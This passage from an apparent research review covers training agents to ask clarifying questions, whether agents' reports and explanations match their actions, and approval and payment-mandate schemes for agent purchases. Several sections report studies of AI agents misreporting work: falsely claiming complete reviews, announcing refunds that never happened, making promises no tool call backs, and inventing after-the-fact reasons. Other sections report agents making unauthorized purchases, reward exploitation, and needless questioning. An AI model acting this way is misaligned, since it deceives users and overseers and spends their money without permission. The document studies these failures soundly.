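The four scores average 0.625, with a standard deviation of about 0.40. The algorithm subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 0.94, 0.81, −0.19 and −1.56. Training therefore makes the first two conversations more likely, the third slightly less likely and the last much less likely. The third scored below average, although the agent booked the right hotel, because the agent made the user do a search it could have done itself.

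A drawback of the upper limit is that an agent can also score 1.00 by booking B on a guess, without asking anything. Asking scores better on average only because guesses often fail. Training on this reward teaches the agent to ask when guessing is risky, but a lucky guess still earns the same score as a well-founded decision.

### What the trained models gained

The scores below use different scales, so they can't be compared between methods. CollabLLM's baseline is the original model with a prompt that encourages it to ask questions. UserRL and Sun and colleagues use the original model as the baseline, and the information-gain method uses the same agents without a clarifier.

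| Method and model | Task | Baseline | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM, Llama-3.1-8B | Document similarity to the target | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Code that passes its tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| | Maths problems solved | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| UserRL, Qwen3-4B | Travel booking score | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Sun and colleagues, Seed-OSS-36B | Finding the right functions | 38.6 | 56.3 |
| | Web research | 18.2% | 26.6% |
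| Information gain, five agents | Customer service | 23.6% | 27.3% |

Wu and colleagues report that training improved task performance by 18.5% on average, but this is relative to low baselines, and the absolute gains were two to four points. Interactivity ratings rose by 46%, but the training reward included a similar rating from a language model, so some increase was to be expected.

UserRL made the largest difference. Its best model, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 0.57 in the travel environment, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model first learned to imitate successful conversations by GPT-4o, which gave it basic skills that reinforcement learning could then improve. Without this step, the models stopped improving early.

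With the information-gain method, agents had little to gain from asking. Qwen3-8B completed 15.4% of the tasks when requests were incomplete and only 18.0% when it received everything the user wanted at the start. The clarifier raised its completion rate to 17.8%, nearly all the improvement possible from better information. Stronger agents gained more. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, rose from 33.3% to 39.7%.

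Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 120 tasks of one kind at a time and tested it on 30 new ones. Precision, recall and the number of tasks solved all improved. One extra success among 30 tasks changes the score by more than three points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### New tasks and real people

Some evidence suggests that trained models learn more than the habits of one kind of task. The strongest comes from Elfeki and colleagues, whose model asked better questions about programming after training only on databases, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than on the tasks it had trained on. The information-gain clarifier trained only on retail conversations, but it raised the agents' average success with airline customers from 24.5% to 29.9%. The airline test has 50 tasks, so this is an average of two or three more tasks per agent.

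UserRL's gains carried over less well to tasks the model had not practised. Qian and colleagues kept three of their eight environments out of training. In two of them, where results are easy to count, the best-trained Qwen3-4B model guessed what the user was thinking of in 25 of 41 games, up from 20 for the original model, and answered 108 of 125 search questions, up from 107. Most of the overall improvement therefore came from the kinds of task it had practised, and travel booking alone makes up almost half of the test.

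Sun and colleagues' model learned to find functions but not to change them. Its success rate on full programming tasks still rose from 29% to about 36% when the request was vague, but fell slightly, from 56% to 53%, when the request was precise.

The information-gain study has no results with real users, and Qian and colleagues tested UserRL with real users in only two guessing games. Their models did better with people than with GPT-4o as the user, because people gave more helpful hints. One player, for example, told the model that an event had happened in the past, "but not that far". They didn't compare trained models with untrained ones in these games, so the result shows that the trained models could work with people, but not that training helped.

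Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with CollabLLM, the original Llama, or Llama prompted to ask questions. CollabLLM users were 17.6% more satisfied than users of the original model and finished 10.4% sooner. People using the prompted version took longest, often because it asked unnecessary questions. Everyone had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether some users would have given up. CollabLLM had no such advantage with the simulated users in *DiscoverLLM*.

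In Sun and colleagues' study, 33 people with programming experience worked with the trained model, the original or GPT-5. On average, they rated the trained model 3.75, the original 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. The trained model resolved 71% of problems and the original 70%, so people probably preferred the trained model to the original for how it worked with them. GPT-5 resolved 85%, but users often felt that it asked too little.

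### Adding a detector instead

Developers often can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change its scaffold, the software and instructions around it. *Ask or Assume* gives one agent the job of detecting missing information and leaves the coding to others. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this arrangement solved 69.4% of programming tasks that had details removed, compared with 61.2% for a single agent using the same model.

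This suggests that the single agent already had much of the ability it needed but didn't use it while coding. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the multi-agent system differed in more than the detector. Splitting up the work could have helped even without better questions.

*CONTRA* (2026) later reported that the *Ask or Assume* method often failed to ask necessary questions on another set of programming tasks. CONTRA's own method looks for a wide range of possible questions, then removes those that aren't worth asking. With a limit of five questions, it best balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

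Matsnev's separate rating of uncertainty about the request is simpler to add because it needs only a prompt. In tests where half of the requests lacked details, it identified which requests needed a question better than two methods that use a single confidence score. On household tasks, its average F1 score across five models was 36% higher than the better of those two methods. But prompts don't always help. *ACCORD*'s instruction to consider uncertainty made weaker models run out of turns.

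None of these studies compares a new scaffold with training using the same model and tasks. A scaffold works with the strongest models available, but usually adds text or extra calls to every task. Training requires more resources at the start, but can make even a small model useful. The information-gain clarifier, with 1.7 billion parameters, helped Qwen3-8B about as much as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1 did as the clarifier, while asking a third as many questions.

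### When training produces needless questions

A model that learns to ask more will sometimes ask when the request is already clear. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on ambiguous and clear questions about short passages. After training on programming tasks, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original Llama. But it also failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

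Whether this is an improvement depends on how often requests are ambiguous. By these figures, the trained model chooses correctly between asking and answering more often only if at least a third of the questions are ambiguous. The threshold is lower when failing to ask a necessary question does more harm than asking a needless one. With the hotel figures, a necessary question gains 15 points after subtracting the user's effort and a needless one loses 5, so the trained model would do better overall if at least 14% of requests were ambiguous.

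Sun and colleagues' experiments show that the proactivity reward can reduce needless questions. Without it, their model asked more and more questions that users couldn't answer or would have to research. With it, the model at first asked more questions that users couldn't answer, then learned to ask fewer, while the number of easy questions kept growing. It still asked real programmers more high-effort questions than the other models did. Some programmers complained that its questions were excessive or generic, or that it got stuck in a loop when they didn't have the details. The simulated user's estimates of effort evidently didn't match the programmers'.

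Small penalties for irrelevant questions can still leave a model with an incentive to ask too many. Under Elfeki and colleagues' reward, finding one of four gaps earns 0.3 at once and another 0.25 at the end. Five irrelevant questions subtract 0.5, so a model that asks six questions, one of them relevant, still gains 0.05. Their model's precision improved, so it didn't exploit this in their tests, but a model trained for longer might.

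A model can also learn to exploit the simulated user. According to the information-gain study, if the simulator reveals the goal in response to any vague question, the model can earn a high reward without learning to ask good ones. The researchers therefore used a strict simulator that answers only specific, relevant questions. This prevents the model from getting by on vague questions but may also discourage open ones, which real customers can often answer.

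UserRL's travel environment comes from *UserBench*, where the simulated user reveals only one preference per message, so a model trained there has no reason to combine its questions. Qian and colleagues and Sun and colleagues tested their models with a different language model playing the user, and the models still did well. But the new simulators followed the same rules about what to reveal, so these tests couldn't detect habits the models had learned from those rules.

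## Can an agent show why it chose, and what should the user confirm?

In November 2026, investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs that he hadn't asked his AI agent to order. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports the exchange that followed. The agent said it had put four cartons of 18 in the cart and couldn't find any note of why it chose four. It then suggested it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list. Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs, and the agent admitted it had added them "without any reason".

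The agent's first reply was accurate, since it had no record. The explanation about a misread list was only a guess, and Smith could refute it because he knew what was on the list. The agent also mentioned "the cart you checked out", so Smith had apparently approved the order himself without noticing the eggs.

### Records, explanations and checks

If an agent records its reason before it acts, it can't later change that reason to suit a complaint. The record may still be incomplete, because a model can write down one reason but choose for a different one. An agent that kept no notes can only write a new explanation afterwards that fits what it still has of the conversation. Smith's agent gave two different explanations in a row.

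People can check some things without relying on the agent's account. A program can compare the price in the agent's message with the price the search tool returned, and a tester can repeat the choice with the hotels in a different order. *From Features to Actions* (2026) notes that most methods for explaining language models work after the fact, and that an explanation of an agent must cover its sequence of tool calls as well as its final text.

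Suppose the hotel agent books C without asking the user anything. With some invented prices, a complete record would contain:

| Entry | Content | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Options returned | A: €70, guests complain of traffic. B: €140, faces a courtyard. C: €100, some street noise | The search tool's own log |
| Preferences stated | One room for one night; the user is paying for the trip | The user's messages |
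| Preferences assumed | Price matters most (probability 0.6) or quiet does (0.4) | Ask the user |
| Options rejected | A: 60 points worse than B if the user wants quiet. B: 50 points worse than A if price matters most | Recalculate from the utilities |
| Reason for the choice | C has the highest expected utility, 70 against 66 and 60 | Recalculate |
| Action taken | Booking request for C and the hotel's reply | The hotel's system |

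Before booking, the agent should write every entry except the last. The booking software should save the search results and the hotel's reply automatically, because an agent that misreads a price can copy the mistake into its notes.

The assumed preferences need their own entry, or the agent may later treat them as facts. *CARTBench* (2026), a test of shopping advice, found that every model it covered treated unknown preferences, possessions or circumstances as settled. Two other faults caused most of the failures. The models made claims about products that the evidence didn't support, and they treated a product's listed features as a guarantee that it would suit the user. "Hotel C faces a side street, so you'll sleep well" would be an example of the second.

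The record should include rejected options because an agent can drop a good one without noticing. According to *MMShopBench* (2026), a product that meets every requirement may appear in the search results but be left out of the agent's final selection. The paper proposes that the model check each candidate's title, picture and details against the requirements and put the confirmed ones first. But the model has inferred those requirements from the conversation, so a product that passes the check can still be wrong for the user.

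### Do agents report what they did?

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with records of their tool calls. They gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as vetting mathematical proofs or checking whether payment software was ready for release. All the files fit in each model's context window. They also asked the agents to explain how much they had reviewed.

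A program counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each report disclosed the gap.

| Model | Covered every file | If not: admitted the gap | If not: didn't mention it | If not: claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
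| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed faults planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had reviewed everything. This result comes from file review rather than shopping, but a booking agent could make the same kind of false claim by saying "I compared all ten hotels" after opening six pages.

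*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, and found that the final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary should leave things out, and the sessions averaged about 60 calls, more than most people would want to read about. But reports on sessions that later needed human correction were no more complete than the others, so readers couldn't tell from the level of detail which sessions would need correction.

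The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed further from it. A hotel agent that planned to check all three hotels for noise, but checked only one, might therefore describe its plan instead of what it did. The study doesn't establish how often the reports were false. The language model that judged individual claims agreed with a human reader on only 55 of 99, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

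In customer service, an agent's final message can be checked against the company's database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) checked 9,876 simulated conversations this way, with agents from eight model families. The agents claimed to have completed the task in 45% of the airline conversations where they failed and 47% of the retail ones, or about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. For example, an agent might announce a refund that the database doesn't show.

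In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device, only 3% of failures ended with such a claim. Agents may be more careful when someone else can see the result, but this was the only setting where the customer could check, and its tasks differed in other ways too.

Asking a second language model to read the conversation didn't work well for detecting false claims. Advani scored how well each method ranked false claims above true ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of five language models scored only 0.65, even with a full description of the task. The models tended to rate confident closing messages as true. A simple program trained on word patterns scored 0.83 on new tasks. For a hotel booking, asking the hotel whether the reservation exists is easier still.

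### Do the stated reasons explain the choice?

An agent can report its actions accurately and still give the wrong reason for them. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes agents' choices. In more than 80,000 trials, 17 models opened two product pages and put the "best" product in the cart. The researchers varied which page came first and sometimes added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of them.

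When the products had the same rating and price, the added line raised Claude Sonnet 4's likelihood of choosing a product by 56 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product it saw. In a version with ordinary ratings and prices, order shifted the choices of 30 people by only about 4 points, and the added line shifted them by about 10. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also found that position had large effects, which differed between models.

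Cherep and colleagues then had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave in their written reasoning. These broadly matched the measured effects of ratings, prices and added lines. But the only categories were price, rating, added line and "other", so the analysis couldn't show whether an agent ever said it chose a product because of its position. The researchers trust the experiments more than the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model decided.

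A tester could check the hotel record in the same way. If the agent books C when the search lists it first and A when the order is reversed, expected utility isn't the full reason for its choice, whatever the record contains.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its behaviour. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation written after a choice can therefore still help a user anticipate what the agent will do next time, but it is weak evidence about any single purchase.

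### Promises that no tool call backs

An agent's closing message may also promise future action. "I'll watch the price and tell you if it drops" is an empty promise if the agent doesn't run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the Tang and colleagues who built Ask2Decide) tests how often agents make such promises. It uses 293 requests for something that outlasts the conversation, such as a reminder, a callback or a preference to remember for next time.

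A response fails if it makes one of three mistakes:

- It promises something the agent has no means of doing.
- It claims to have done something, such as setting a reminder, without a tool call that did it.
- It promises something possible but doesn't make the tool call that would bring it about.

With no tools and no information about when they would run again, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, mostly by saying it couldn't do what the user asked.

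The smaller models did worst on requests to remember something, failing in 82% of responses when they had no memory tool. Even when they had one, 10.4% of their responses across all request types claimed to have saved something without using the tool. A user who believes the agent has saved "I need a quiet room" has no reason to mention it before the next trip.

The researchers tried three remedies on the smaller models. The last column shows the change in how often the agent refused a request it could have carried out.

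| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | |
| State when the agent can run and what it can remember | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Also instruct it to call the right tool or decline | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check each reply and rewrite the faulty ones | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

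Rewriting did best, but the same checker selected the faulty replies and scored the results, which probably inflated rewriting's score. Rewriting also leaves the tool calls unchanged, so the user learns that no reminder exists but still doesn't get one.

The checker sometimes flagged replies that human readers considered acceptable. If none of the disputed replies were failures, the 45.9% would fall, but not below 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own. The check covers only whether the agent made the right kind of tool call, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

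### What approval fails to catch

An accurate record does little for a user who sees it only after the purchase, so many agents ask for approval before they act. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five products in May and June 2026. Claude and Codex asked the user by default, although they also appeared to use a language model to review some actions automatically. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. They couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. An agent would use this kind of browser to book through an ordinary hotel website.

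Approval doesn't help much if people approve too readily. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately, another relied on a language model's review, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

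The rules gave the weakest protection. The share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with separate approval and 14.5 points lower than with automatic review. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions the agent carried out in this group, people had approved 133 when asked.

Since each person set four rules, the group had 35 people and 245 unrequested actions, about 60% of which went through. Separate approval must have let through roughly 40%, which is better but far from reliable. The participants had none of their own money or data at stake, which may have made them less careful.

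A booking can also be within the request and still be a poor choice. If the agent asks "Book hotel C for €100?", the user can check the price but can't tell that the agent rejected a cheaper hotel and a quieter one, or that it guessed what mattered. A more useful confirmation would be:

> I don't know whether price or quiet matters more to you. C costs €100 and has some street noise. A is €30 cheaper but noisy, and B is quiet but costs €40 more. Shall I book C?

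With the utilities from the hotel example, a user who knows their own preference would switch to A or B and get 85 points, after subtracting five for the longer reply, instead of 70.

Asking the user to confirm a choice works only if the user can judge the options. The first-time buyer of hiking boots in Saracay and colleagues' example could sincerely approve a pair with the wrong soles. Unless the agent has explained the soles, the buyer's approval is good evidence that they accept the price and colour, but not that the boots are suitable.

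### When do people want to confirm?

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people, two of whom were or became co-authors, how much an agent should do on its own. The participants played customers buying clothes or booking hotels and judged 270 cases in total. In each case, they could refuse the purchase, ask to confirm it first, or let the agent buy automatically.

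Even when the product suited the customer, the evidence was good, the price was normal and a return was possible, people favoured an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgements and wanted to confirm first in 33. People were more willing to let agents book hotels than buy clothes, choosing automatic purchase in 50% of hotel judgements and 25% of clothing judgements.

The researchers then told 16 models that the user had delegated the purchase and wanted no unnecessary interruptions. When a participant hadn't authorized an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway between 39% and 87% of the time. The instruction itself encourages buying, though. More cautious wording reduced these unauthorized purchases, but it also made the models hold back when people would have let them proceed.

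Some models bought products even though they had recorded a reason not to. Each model had to record whether the product information resolved the customer's main concern, such as whether a room was quiet. In 60% of purchases made on missing or conflicting information, the model had identified the problem. Models also bought 89% of the products described as a poor match for the customer's taste. Requiring an agent to write down its assessment therefore doesn't ensure that the agent will act on it.

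A separate check was more effective. The researchers had a smaller model read only the product information and the customer's concern, then replace the purchase with a request for confirmation if the evidence was insufficient. This stopped every purchase made on weak evidence. With the most permissive instruction, the check asked for confirmation 181 times, whereas confirming every purchase would have required 657 requests. The test cases made missing evidence fairly obvious, so a check on real product pages would probably make more mistakes.

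People disagreed widely about when an agent should ask, but each person's judgements were fairly consistent. After 30 to 40 answers from one person, a simple statistical model predicted with a median accuracy of 79% whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. Answers about clothes didn't transfer well to hotels, though only one participant was tested on this.

These results suggest that an agent should confirm a booking when it can't be cancelled, when the evidence on a stated concern is weak, or when an assumed preference decides the choice. If the user has allowed it, the agent can book a cancellable room without asking, but it should still report the assumption while the booking can be changed. The models in the study were poor at making this distinction. With the most permissive instruction, they held back from only 10% of non-refundable hotel bookings. They almost always stayed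 within an explicit price limit, which is a good reason to put limits in a form that software can enforce.

### What a signed instruction proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns such limits into signed documents that shops and payment companies can check. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported the protocol's launch. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers what it may pay.

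If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it directly. If the agent is to buy while the user is away, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts the limits, such as one room for Thursday at no more than €150.
2. A trusted screen, which ordinary software controls instead of a language model, shows the limits to the user and obtains signed approval.
3. The agent finds a room, and the hotel signs the exact terms of the booking.
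4. The agent signs mandates for that booking and sends them with the ones the user approved.
5. The hotel and the payment provider check the booking against the limits. If it passes, they complete it and return signed receipts.

The signatures make later changes detectable. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together are evidence of what the user and each company saw. The specification lets trusted agent providers vouch for a mandate, so a valid signature doesn't always come from the user's own key.

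Even a perfect signature can't reveal a preference that the user never stated. Hotels A, B and C all cost less than €150, so the agent could book any of them under the signed limits. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. Developers can add new kinds of limit if they define exactly how to test them, so a user could require a score of at least 8 out of 10 for quiet, but only after someone has discovered that quiet matters. If Smith had signed for his groceries, the mandate would have proved that he approved a cart containing 72 eggs, but not that he wanted them.

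Few shops appear to use AP2 yet. Lumar, a company that audits websites, described adoption in July 2026 as "early pilots" on its page *AP2*. The page also reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, took over AP2 in April. The August 2026 version of UCP, a common standard for purchases through agents, makes AP2 mandates optional, and they apply only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

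For now, the user may have to pay for an agent's misunderstanding. In October 2026, KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported that US customers can dispute unauthorized card charges and certain billing errors. But banks including Bank of America and Capital One warn that a charge may stand if the customer authorized the agent to buy and it misunderstood what they wanted. A traveller who signed the €150 limit and then couldn't sleep in hotel A would probably have little to dispute, because the booking met every condition they signed.
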